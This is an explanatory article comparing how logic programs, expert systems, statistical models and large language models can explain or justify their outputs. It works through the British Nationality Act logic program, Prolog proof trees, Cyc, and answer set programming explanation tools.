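# Which AI systems can justify their outputs? Logic programs, production rules, pattern recognisers and large language models compared

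## What does it mean for a program to justify its answer?

People who receive a diagnosis, credit decision, translation or mathematical proof from an AI system often want reasons for it. These reasons may describe how the system arrived at its output, or they may give grounds for thinking the output is correct. A system can do well at one and fail at the other. Since the 1970s, researchers have worked on getting systems to provide reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. But as Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026), neither that regulation nor the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines "explanation", and the AI Act does not use the word "justification" for any of the duties it creates.

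### Four kinds of system

A logic program is a list of facts and rules in a formal language. Each rule has a conclusion and some conditions, and the conclusion must hold whenever the conditions do. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) uses a toy program in which a donkey over ten counts as old, and an old donkey will be sold unless it is a musician. The facts are that d is a donkey and that d is 25. A solver, a general-purpose program for working out what such rules imply, can then conclude that d is old and, assuming d is not a musician, that d will be sold. Anyone who asks why can inspect the derivation, which consists of the conclusion, the rules that yield it, the facts those rules use and the assumption that d is not a musician.

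Rule-based expert systems store a human specialist's knowledge as production rules, which are if-then rules that act on a store of current facts. When the facts satisfy a rule's conditions, the rule fires and adds its conclusion to the store, which may trigger more rules. Other expert systems, such as MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, work backwards from a hypothesis to the rules that would establish it. The rules resemble those of a logic program, but the order in which the designer writes them can affect what the system does. If the designers made the program keep a trace, it leaves a record of the steps it executed. Southwick, in *Explaining reasoning* (1991), imagines a car-repair system that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a stalled engine. Its trace would show that the user reported spluttering and that a rule links spluttering to the filter.

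Developers build a pattern recogniser by collecting examples with the right answers attached, such as past borrowers and whether each one defaulted, rather than by writing rules. A training procedure then finds numbers that reproduce those answers as well as it can. In the simplest case the result is a scorecard. Tajouri and colleagues give one that multiplies recent defaults by 0.5, then subtracts 0.2 times income and 0.3 times a credit-history measure. A total above a threshold means the loan is refused. A clerk could redo this sum by hand. A neural network also multiplies and adds, but through many layers and with perhaps millions of learned numbers, called weights. Every weight can be inspected, but Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch observe in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2024) that it is far from clear what a node in a neural network represents, whereas each node of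 a decision tree is a readable rule.

A large language model is also a neural network, and it outputs text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. Training sets the model's weights, often many billions of them, first to predict the next token across a huge body of writing, and later to produce answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. To produce a token, the model converts the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through its layers. The intermediate results, called internal activations, differ for every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. The last layer gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

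Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. It consists of ordinary tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for later ones, so the chain can shape the answer. But much of the calculation happens in the activations and never turns into words. A developer can inspect the weights, activations and text, while a customer usually has only the text. The customer can ask the model for its reasons, but this self-explanation is also generated text, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to match the activations that produced the original answer.

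### Explaining the process and justifying the answer

A process explanation describes how a system reached a particular output. A justification gives grounds on which another party can judge that the output is right or well supported. Tajouri and colleagues make almost the same distinction, but for them a justification aims to make a decision acceptable to the person it affects. Under their definition, persuasive enough reasons could justify a wrong decision.

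*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a case of explanation without justification. A simple, fully transparent algorithm ranks patients waiting for organs. It weighs legitimate factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. A patient with such a car can get a complete and truthful explanation of her place in the queue, and from it she can see that the decision was a bad one.

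Mathematics offers the reverse case, in which an opaque search produces a correct answer with a proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof, and a small trusted component, the kernel, checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules (*Studying proof data with proof theory*, 2026). Faulty automation can waste time, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces (*Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, 2026). In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), language-model agents wrote all the Lean code for a known theorem in quantum complexity theory. Lean checked the proofs, which depend only on three standard axioms of classical mathematics. Readers can accept the theorem without knowing how the agents found each step. People did have to read the formal statement, because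 the kernel cannot check whether it means what the mathematicians intended. An author of the original paper audited it with the project team.

Babic and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not normally ask what moved the trial judge. Babic and colleagues argue that people should judge AI the same way, so a reliable system with good normative reasons behind its decisions deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

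An obvious objection is that a good reason can hide the real one. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says that it hires locally to support the local economy, but the effect, and perhaps the real purpose, is to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. This objection has little force against a proof, which contains all the grounds anyone needs, but a lot against a hiring filter, because a respectable reason for one rejection leaves the hidden rule in place for the next thousand applications. Babic and colleagues could reply that justification includes examining the pattern of outcomes, which they do want people to do. That would probably expose the filter to someone with data on many applicants, but not to a rejected applicant who has data only on their own case.

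In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues take the stricter view that learned systems cannot explain themselves at all, and that rationales generated afterwards by other software may not be the actual reasons. They would assign any task that needs explaining to agents built on explicit knowledge. In their demonstration, two simulated robots search a flat for lost keys while panels display traces of their reasoning. This shows that such traces are feasible, but not whether such agents could do the work that people now give to language models.

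Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "justification" has at least three meanings in this literature:

- **A derivation.** For Eiter and colleagues a justification is a kind of explanation, typically a step-by-step derivation of a conclusion from a program's rules.

- **The reason a rule is sensible.** Southwick uses the word this way. The rule linking a spluttering engine to the fuel filter is reasonable because a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, and the rule itself omits that fact. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), developers of early expert systems began to add justifications when plain restatements of the rules proved inadequate.

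- **Grounds for believing an answer.** Biran and McKeown, in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), want to help people without machine-learning expertise justify their trust in a prediction.

Only grounds for belief bear directly on whether an output is right. A derivation provides such grounds if its rules and facts are true, and the reason behind a rule helps if the rule fits the case. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) notes that some authors use "justification" as a synonym for "explanation", so a claim that a system "justifies its outputs" is unclear unless we know which sense its author means.

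### Faithful, plausible and complete

Suppose a bank's loan program refuses every application from certain postcodes. A separate component then prints whichever respectable reason best fits the applicant's file. When a woman who lives in one of those postcodes and earns 900 euros a month applies, the program prints "income too low".

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), give the usual terms for this problem. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. The loan message is plausible because 900 euros is not much, but unfaithful because income played no part in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.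 The loan program is not far-fetched, since Lyu and colleagues cite experiments, some on credit prediction, in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on features such as race and gender.

An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Lyu and colleagues point out that a copy of all a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince no one. At the other extreme, a developer could ask users which features they would rely on and present their answers as the model's reasons. Users would find this explanation entirely plausible, even though it would have nothing to do with the model.

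An account is complete if it includes everything that made a difference to the output. If the loan program were changed to refuse only people who live in a listed postcode and also earn under 1,200 euros, "Income too low" would be true but incomplete. It would omit the postcode, which the applicant would most want to contest. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) uses "completeness" a little differently, to mean how accurately an account describes a system's operation, so its definition includes faithfulness. It notes that a list of every operation and parameter in a neural network is a complete explanation, but people cannot easily interpret it. This is true under either definition. Shorter accounts are easier to follow but leave things out.

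Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. For example, a tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the tool, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but no highlight would reflect how the model worked. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. The problem is most awkward for language models, whose free-text explanations, according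 to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), are more plausible than those from other methods but carry no guarantee of faithfulness. Because any readable explanation of a large model is an approximation and will fail somewhere, Jacovi and Goldberg would treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

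### Three questions to ask of any account

1. **Is the account read off the computation or composed separately?** A trace comes from the run itself. The loan program's message comes from a component that had no part in the refusal. Separate composition is sometimes deliberate: Lacave and Diez, in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (2004), describe "reconstructive" explanation, whose designers noted that human experts also skip steps and bring in arguments they never used when solving the problem. An account with a direct link to the computation has a better claim to be faithful, though Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this too needs testing. Researchers had treated attention weights, which are numbers inside some neural networks that set how much each word counts, as built-in explanations, and later work cast doubt on them.

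2. **Does the output change when the cited reason changes?** On the counterfactual view of causation, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. So raise the applicant's income to 3,000 euros, keep her postcode, and run the original loan program again. It still refuses her, and the printed reason fails. A failure is weaker evidence when there are several sufficient causes. If a low income and a listed postcode were each enough for a refusal, raising her income alone would change nothing, even though her income really was a reason. The tester would have to move her to an unlisted postcode first and then vary the income.

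3. **Can the recipient check the account without trusting the system?** Anyone with a copy of a Lean proof can run the kernel on it, or an independently written checker, and need not trust whoever or whatever wrote it. Somebody still has to read the theorem's formal statement, because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses, a valid proof may establish something other than the intended claim. The loan applicant is much worse off. She can confirm from her payslip that she earns 900 euros, but she cannot see what the threshold is, or whether the program ever compared her income with one.

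## How does a logic program show why its answer follows?

The best-known demonstration of a logic program that explains its answers comes from law. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes turning most of a 1981 British statute into about 500 rules that a computer could run. Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote the translation in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The group never meant to build a working legal service and tested the program on only a limited number of real and invented people. One invented person, a baby called Peter, is a good worked example.

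### Horn clauses and backward chaining

The program consists of Horn clauses. A Horn clause has the form "A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ", with exactly one conclusion, A, and zero or more conditions, B₁ to Bₙ. A clause with no conditions is a fact, such as "William is the father of Peter". Many clauses contain variables, which can stand for anyone or anything. For example, "Z is a parent of X if Z is the father of X" holds for every pair of people.

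Prolog, a programming language based on Horn clauses, answers questions by backward chaining. It starts from the goal, the statement it is trying to prove, and looks for a clause whose conclusion matches it. Two expressions match if some choice of values for their variables makes them identical. The clause's conditions then become new goals, which Prolog works through in order until it reaches facts.

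Suppose the goal is to find a Z who is a parent of Peter. This matches the conclusion of the clause about fathers if X is Peter, which leaves the goal of finding a Z who is Peter's father. The fact about William matches that goal if Z is William, so William answers the original question. When a goal matches nothing, Prolog goes back to its latest choice of clause and tries the next one.

### Is Peter a British citizen?

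Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or settled in the country. In a shortened notation, Sergot and colleagues' rules for this are:

```
acquires(X, Date, section_1_1) if
    born_in_uk(X) and
    born_on(X, Date) and
    after_commencement(Date) and
    qualifying_parent(X, Date)

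qualifying_parent(X, Date) if parent(Z, X) and citizen(Z, Date)
qualifying_parent(X, Date) if parent(Z, X) and settled(Z, Date)

parent(Z, X) if father(Z, X)
parent(Z, X) if mother(Z, X)
```

The Act took effect on 1 January 1983. Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, and William is his father. To find out whether Peter acquired citizenship under section 1(1), Prolog takes these steps:

1. The goal `acquires(peter, Date, section_1_1)` matches the conclusion of the first rule, with X as Peter. The rule's four conditions become the new goals.
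2. `born_in_uk(peter)` matches a fact.
3. `born_on(peter, Date)` matches a fact if Date is 3 May 1983. That value now replaces Date in the goals that remain.
4. The program compares 3 May with 1 January 1983 and finds that it is later.
5. `qualifying_parent(peter, 3 May 1983)` matches the first of the two rules about parents. Its first condition leads to William, as before, and its second is now the goal of showing that William was a citizen on that day.

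William was born in 1952, so section 1(1) does not apply to him. He qualifies under section 11(1), which made people British citizens on the day the Act took effect if, immediately before, they were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had a right of abode in the UK. William met both conditions.

A further rule gets from acquiring citizenship to having it. A person is a citizen on a given date if they are alive, acquired citizenship on or before that date, and have not since lost it. The program treats "have not lost it" as true if it cannot show the opposite. This is the finished proof tree for the question of whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, without the routine checks on William:

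```
Peter is a citizen on 16 January 1984, by section 1(1)
    Peter is alive on 16 January 1984
    Peter acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983, by section 1(1)
        Peter was born in the UK
        Peter was born on 3 May 1983
        3 May 1983 is after commencement
        Peter has a qualifying parent on 3 May 1983
            William is a parent of Peter
                William is the father of Peter
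            William is a citizen on 3 May 1983, by section 11(1)
                William was a citizen of the UK and Colonies
                William had the right of abode
    16 January 1984 is after 3 May 1983
    Peter has not lost his citizenship
```

Each line follows by one rule from the lines indented directly beneath it. The lines with nothing beneath them are facts or calculations, except the last, which the program accepts because it could not prove the opposite.

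### Three lines of Prolog that build the tree

Prolog normally returns only the answer. To get the tree as well, a programmer can write a meta-interpreter, which is a Prolog program that runs other Prolog programs. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland, *Meta Interpreters* (2001), contain one with three clauses. With the names changed, it looks like this (`:-` is Prolog's sign for "if", and a comma between goals means "and"):

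```
prove(true, true).
prove((A, B), (TreeA, TreeB)) :- prove(A, TreeA), prove(B, TreeB).
prove(Goal, because(Goal, Tree)) :- clause(Goal, Body), prove(Body, Tree).
```

`prove` takes a goal and returns a tree. The first line handles the goal `true`, which leaves nothing to prove. Prolog stores a fact as a rule whose only condition is `true`, so the proof of a fact ends there. The second line handles a pair of conditions by proving one, then the other, and putting their trees side by side. It also handles longer lists of conditions, because B can itself be a pair.

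The third line does most of the work. `clause(Goal, Body)` fetches a rule whose conclusion matches the goal and puts its conditions in `Body`. The interpreter proves those conditions and then records that the goal holds because of the resulting tree. If someone asks it to prove `parent(Z, peter)`, it returns the answer that Z is William together with this tree:

```
because(parent(william, peter), because(father(william, peter), true))
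```

Trees in this form soon become hard to read. *Meta-Interpreter to Build Proof Trees*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an example that shows which light in a house is lit. The tree traces the wiring from the bulb through a switch and a circuit breaker to the outside supply, with brackets nested many levels deep. According to the textbook, it takes a skilled user to understand such a tree even when it is properly formatted. The usual solution is to let the user move down the tree by asking "how". Each "how" displays one rule and the conditions that satisfied it, and the user picks a condition to examine next.

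### APES and its questions

Sergot and colleagues ran their rules in APES, an extended version of Prolog that Peter Hammond and Sergot had written. *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot* credits Sergot with its main idea, "query-the-user", which lets a program ask the user for a fact when a proof needs it. Sergot later helped apply APES to the pension rules of India's central government.

In Peter's case, the program started with the rules and the date the Act took effect. The user supplied everything about Peter and William. When APES prompted the user to name Peter's father, the user could type "why" instead of answering. APES then printed the chain of rules leading from that question up to Peter's citizenship, along with the conditions it had already established. Once APES had reached an answer on Peter's citizenship, the user could type "how" to see the top rule with its four conditions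 numbered, and "how 2" to expand the second condition.

The user also had to state whether William had been adopted or found abandoned as a baby, because the program tried other routes to citizenship before section 11(1). These questions do not appear in the finished proof, since a proof tree shows only the derivation that succeeded.

APES could not settle everything by asking for plain facts, because the Act contains vague phrases, such as "good character", that it never defines. Sergot and colleagues' simple solution was to have the program assume that such a condition holds and include it in the answer. The program then concludes, for example, that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The answer shows which judgement is left to a person.

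### Why the tree is faithful

The tree matches what produced the answer because the same steps produce both. The third line of the meta-interpreter puts into the tree the same rule that `clause` fetched to prove the goal. Unlike the bank's imagined loan program, the program has no separate component that could supply a more respectable reason. A reader can also check each step without looking at the others, by confirming that the rule is in the program and that the lines beneath the conclusion satisfy the rule's conditions. Sergot and colleagues point out that this is harder in conventional languages, where the effect of a statement can depend on what ran before it.

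A fact in the tree may not have been necessary for the conclusion, as with the loan applicant who had two sufficient grounds for refusal. If Peter's mother was also a British citizen, the program could reach the same conclusion without William, but Prolog reports the first proof it finds.

Real Prolog programs also use features outside pure Horn-clause logic, and these can weaken the account:

- **Cuts.** A cut is an instruction to stop considering alternatives. Suppose that one rule classes anyone under 18 as a minor and then cuts, and the next classes anyone at all as an adult. The program works, because it only gets to the second rule when the first has failed. But the tree for a 30-year-old would show an adult by a rule with no conditions, and the person's age would appear nowhere. Sterling and Yalçinalp (1989), in *Explaining Prolog Based Expert Systems Using a Layered Meta-Interpreter*,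 dealt with this by recording failures as well as successes, so that an explanation can include the rule that did not apply.

- **Built-in operations.** Prolog does arithmetic with machine code, not with clauses that a meta-interpreter can open. The textbook's version has an extra line that runs such operations directly and writes "built in" in the tree. For the comparison of two dates this hardly matters, since anyone can redo it, but a long calculation would be a closed box.

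- **Side effects.** A Prolog program can change its own facts while it runs. The Nationality Act refers in places to people who would have become citizens if they had not died. A programmer could handle this by deleting the death, running the ordinary rules and putting the death back. Sergot and colleagues rejected this method because it sacrifices the logic of the representation, and they wrote extra rules instead. With the deletion method, a reader who checked the tree afterwards would be comparing it with a different set of facts from the one that produced it.

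### When the rules misstate the law

A tree can be faithful and still support a wrong answer, because a rule in it may be false. Section 50 of the Act treated a man as the father only of his legitimate children. Sergot and colleagues left this restriction out of the published demonstration to keep it simple. If William had never married Peter's mother, his citizenship would not have counted, but the program would still have printed the same tree, with every step following from the rules.

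The group found many such problems because later sections of the Act kept changing the meaning of earlier ones. They compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A computer can derive consequences from axioms with complete rigour, but nobody has an equally rigorous way to justify the axioms, so the group saw no alternative to trial and error.

A reader can at least compare a rule with the section it translates, which is much easier if the two look alike. *Hierarchical formalizations* (Routen and Bench-Capon, 1991) gives the example of a British pension for people who were already over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. An expert interviewed in August 1978 might have summarised this as "men over 95 and women over 90". A program with that rule would have been wrong within a year, because everyone concerned would have got older, but it would still have produced well-formed proofs.

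Exceptions make a program's rules harder to check against a statute. The Housing Act 1985 defines a secure tenancy in one subsection and lists exceptions in several other places. A programmer can combine them all in one long rule, which may be logically correct, but a reader then has to search the whole statute to check it. Routen and Bench-Capon would prefer to keep the statute's structure, including its statements about which sections override which, but the result no longer runs as a simple logic program.

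### A proof is not yet an argument

Even a correct tree of goals may be a poor explanation for the person who asked. Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery, in *Argument-based explanation of logic programs*, accept that the tree reflects the program's reasoning faithfully, but object that it gives all premises the same status. In their example, a man is old if he is over 70, unless he is Tibetan, on the supposition that Tibetans live exceptionally long. Asked why John is old, the program answers that he is a man, that his age is 80, that 80 is greater than 70, and that it cannot show that he is Tibetan. Most people would be satisfied with "he is 80". They want an argument that contains enough to convince them, rather than a proof, which contains every premise.

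Nothing in the logic marks which premises are important, so Bench-Capon, Coenen and Orton (1993) have the programmer label each condition with its role. The labels do not affect the proof. A modified meta-interpreter uses them to place each condition in a scheme adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into a claim, the data for it, a warrant that justifies the step from data to claim, and possible rebuttals. *Argument-Based Explanation of the British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* applies the method to the first six sections of the Act.

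| Label | Role of the condition | In the rule about age | In section 1(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| class | what must hold before the rule is relevant | is a man | was born in the UK |
| data | the facts that support the claim | has a certain age | has a certain birth date; has a parent who is a citizen or settled |
| cond | a test on those facts | the age is over 70 | the date is after commencement |
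| qual | an exception | is not Tibetan | none |

A fifth label, "system", marks calculations that the user need not see.

Bench-Capon and colleagues' test case was Danny, born in the UK on 8 April 1973, who applied for registration as a citizen on 23 August 1985. The ordinary "how" explanation lists his entitlement to register and his application side by side, and includes lines such as "1983 = 1973 + 10". With the labels, a user who asks why Danny is a citizen first sees his application, which also explains when his citizenship began. The user can then ask what this presupposes and learn that Danny was entitled to register, or ask "unless?" and see the exception concerning long absences from the country. The labelled explanation is easier to follow, although their evidence is their own comparison of the two outputs, not a trial with users.

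Danny's case also shows that an explanation that leaves out premises can hide mistakes. Under the Act, this route was open only to people born after commencement who had turned ten before they applied. The program's rules omit the first requirement, so they accept a boy born ten years too early. They also test whether he is ten today instead of on the day he applied. The "how" listing includes today's date, which could alert a careful reader to the second mistake. In the labelled dialogue, the user is satisfied by Danny's date of birth and stops before today's date appears. Bench-Capon and colleagues intended the program only as an illustration, and its user could have asked for more. Still, an auditor may need the premises that most readers find tedious, so a system should keep the whole tree available behind the shorter argument.

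### Cyc's claim to a complete trace

Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a logical language, has taken four decades and about 2,000 person-years, and its knowledge base holds tens of millions of handwritten statements. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which proposes joining Cyc to language models, makes the most ambitious claim for this kind of explanation. It states that Cyc produces a complete, auditable trace of the reasoning behind every argument it makes, including the source of each fact and rule. Lenat founded the project.

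In the worked example, Cyc has to determine whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. From the rules that a daughter is one of a person's children and that people love their children, it concludes that this person loves this daughter. It also has rules that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. Together these imply that the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption, and the chain of steps is the answer to "why?".

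The steps are logically sound, but the premises are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc often finds arguments on both sides and has to choose between them. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc can conclude that he speaks Spanish at home, because most Spaniards do, or that he speaks Basque, because Lenat and Marcus say most residents of Vitoria do. Cyc chooses the second argument because it is more specific. A complete account of the answer has to include the rejected argument and the reason Cyc rejected it.

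The support for the claim comes mostly from Cyc's design. Cyc reasons with explicit statements, so it can record each step, and templates turn the record into stilted but readable English. Lenat and Marcus also describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc looked for causal chains to explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain linked a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. Such chains also predicted intermediate effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look up in patients' records. Having the steps therefore lets people test the reasoning against new evidence. But the paper gives no success rate for these predictions and reports no audit of whether Cyc's traces are complete.

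Such an audit is worth having because Cyc relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each with its own shortcuts. Lenat's team switched off its general theorem prover about a decade before the paper because it was too slow for the huge knowledge base. More than a million queries in a row that were left to it had run out of time. One of the specialised reasoners answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a stored result, where a general prover would follow dozens of links from place to larger place. Someone checking that step would want to see the links, but Lenat and Marcus do not explain whether the trace restores them or records only the lookup.

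## Can a logic program explain a negative answer or a solver's choice?

The last line of Peter's proof tree, that he has not lost his citizenship, relies on negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true when every way of showing Q fails. Sergot and colleagues explain that this depends on the closed-world assumption that a statement is false if the program cannot derive it.

A logic program can justify a "yes" by printing one successful derivation, but it answers "no" only when every possible derivation fails, so a "no" has no proof tree of its own. The program could list everything it tried, but few readers would want the list, and they could not use it to check whether the program had all the relevant facts.

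### A baby with unknown parents

The citizenship rules contain a default of this kind. Under section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act 1981, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts, "unless the contrary is shown", as born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled. Sergot and colleagues first wrote the condition about parents as a double negative:

```
not (not born_to_qualifying_parent(X))
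```

In ordinary logic the two negations cancel out, so someone would have to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, which nobody knows. If both are read as negation as failure and the parents are unknown, the program cannot show that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby has none. It then takes the contrary to have been shown and refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act intends.

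The group wrote a separate rule for the contrary. A baby has no qualifying parent if one known person is the father, another is the mother, and neither qualifies. When a parent is unknown, this rule cannot apply, so the program fails to show the contrary and the baby is a citizen. The program asks the user whether a parent does not qualify, because defining this in full would have taken too many extra rules.

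The conclusion that the baby is a citizen still depends on a lack of evidence against it. If someone later traces the parents and finds that neither qualified, the conclusion has to be withdrawn, and Sergot and colleagues note that the Act makes no provision for withdrawing it. Two officials with different files could get opposite answers from the same rules without either program making a mistake, so an explanation of the baby's citizenship should include what was known at the time.

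Kowalski points out a more general problem in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, which is that negation as failure treats the listed ways of meeting a definition as the only ways, whether or not the programmer meant that. Kowalski suggests that programmers declare which lists are complete and use negation as failure only for those definitions. Section 37(4) of the Act is such a declaration, since it rules out holding any of the statuses it covers except under the Act. A reader can check a "no" by going through the items on a list declared complete.

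### A program with two answers

Negation can also leave a program with more than one acceptable answer. In full, the donkey program in Eiter and colleagues' survey has two rules that refer to each other:

```
sold(D)     if donkey(D) and old(D) and not musician(D)
musician(D) if donkey(D) and not sold(D)
old(D)      if donkey(D) and age(D, A) and A > 10
donkey(d)
age(d, 25)
```

Prolog would never finish with this program. To show that d is sold, it has to fail to show that d is a musician, which sends it back to whether d is sold. Answer set programming instead looks for whole sets of statements that fit the rules. The test for a candidate set has three steps:

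1. Delete every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts.
2. Remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, since the candidate satisfies them.
3. Derive everything that follows. If the result is exactly the candidate, it is an answer set.

In one candidate, d is a 25-year-old donkey that is old and sold. The test deletes the musician rule, because that rule requires that d is not sold, and drops the "not musician" condition from the sold rule. The remaining rules yield exactly the candidate, so it passes. The candidate in which d is a musician instead of sold passes in the same way. A candidate in which d is both sold and a musician fails, because the test deletes both rules and leaves nothing to derive either statement. A candidate in which d is neither also fails, because both rules remain and yield both statements.

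Solvers such as clingo usually find these sets by guessing and checking rather than by building proof trees. They first ground the program, replacing each variable with every value it could take, and then search for combinations of true and false that work. Fandinno and Schulz (2018) remark in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* that, because of this method, the natural answer to why something is a solution is only that it "fulfils the requirements of an answer set". A log of the search would be a faithful process explanation, but it would be full of guesses and dead ends.

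Most explanation tools therefore take the finished answer set and work out how the rules support it. Each step in the resulting explanation is a correct application of a rule, so the explanation shows that the answer fits the program, but not how the solver found it. Peter's proof tree showed both, because Prolog found the answer by building the proof.

### Leaving out the negatives

The tool xclingo explains only true statements. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2024) describes the method behind its current version. The tool assigns each true statement one rule that yields it and draws arrows to the statement from the rule's positive conditions. No grounded rule may be assigned to two statements, and the arrows may not form a cycle, so no statement can support itself. In the donkey example, the graph shows that d is sold because d is a donkey and old, but it leaves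 out the condition that d is not a musician.

Cabalar and Muñiz defend this omission with the example of a light switch. The light comes on when someone presses the switch, unless a fuse has blown, the bulb is broken, or there is a blackout and no generator. Most people would accept "someone pressed the switch" as the explanation and would not want a list of faults that did not happen. In the donkey example, however, only the omitted condition distinguishes one answer set from the other.

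They prove that their method produces every explanation that fits their definition and no others. There can be a great many explanations. In their example, squads of one captain and two riflemen stand on a row of hills. Both riflemen fire when their captain signals, and the next captain signals on hearing a shot. The program has a single answer set, but either rifleman could have caused each signal after the first, so *n* squads give 2ⁿ explanations, or more than a million for 20 squads. xclingo can produce one, several or all of them on request.

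### Assuming as little as possible

Another tool, xASP2, includes false statements but tries to take few of them for granted. *Advancements in xASP, an XAI System for Answer Set Programming* (2023) says that assuming every false statement to be false would give an "explanation by faith". The paper's example is a network of six nodes, each coloured red, green or blue, with no two neighbours the same colour. A finished colouring makes 12 statements of the form "this node has that colour" false. The tool needs to assume that only three of them are false: "f is red", "f is blue" and "e is red". It follows that f is green and e is blue, and the rules then determine the other four colours.

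The tool explains every other false statement by showing either that each rule that could yield it has a failed condition, or that its truth would break a constraint. For example, e cannot be green if its neighbour c is green. The tool can therefore answer some "why not" questions. In *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023), a user asks why a robot did not put a block down at the start of a plan, and the graph traces this to the robot not yet holding the block.

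The team needed such a tool for a commercial program that had two answer sets when they expected one. Investigating by hand had taken about three weeks of full-time work. xASP2 produced a graph for the unexpected statement in about 15 seconds. The graph used 30 of the program's 420 rules and 11 of its 651 facts, and only one of its 20 end points was an assumption. This leaves much less to search for a mistake, although the 15 seconds covers only producing the graph and not finding the fault.

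### Giving "no" its own rules

A third system, s(CASP), can derive negative answers, as Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) explain in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*. The system collects all the rules that could make a statement true. The statement is false if all of those rules fail, and a rule fails if at least one of its conditions fails. s(CASP) uses this to write "dual" rules that define when the statement is false. It then works backwards from the user's question, much as Prolog does.

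Their example concerns treatment for a patient called Peter (not the baby). In a shortened notation, the program's rules are:

```
intraocular_lens  if corrective_lens and not glasses and not contact_lens
corrective_lens   if short_sighted and not laser_surgery
laser_surgery     if short_sighted and not tight_on_money and not corrective_lens
tight_on_money    if student and not rich_parents
glasses           if corrective_lens and not practical and not contact_lens
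contact_lens      if corrective_lens and not afraid_to_touch_eyes
                     and not long_sighted and not glasses
practical         if likes_sports
```

Peter is a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid to touch his eyes. The program recommends an intraocular lens, which a surgeon implants in the eye. To explain this, s(CASP) has to show why laser surgery is not the recommendation. It generates three dual rules:

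```
not laser_surgery if not short_sighted
not laser_surgery if short_sighted and tight_on_money
not laser_surgery if short_sighted and not tight_on_money and corrective_lens
```

Peter is short-sighted, so the first rule fails, but the second succeeds. The explanation, put into plain English, is:

```
Peter should have an intraocular lens
    He should have a corrective lens
        He is short-sighted
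        He should not have laser surgery
            He is short of money
                He is a student
                There is no evidence that his parents are rich
    He should not have glasses
        He cares about practicality
            He likes sports
    He should not have contact lenses
        He is afraid to touch his eyes
```

A doctor can now see why the program rejected each alternative. But the program still relies on the closed-world assumption. It has no rule or fact about the parents being rich, so it assumes they are not. If someone added that they were rich, there would be two answer sets, one with the implant and one with laser surgery. The tree at least shows the doctor that they should ask whether the parents are rich.

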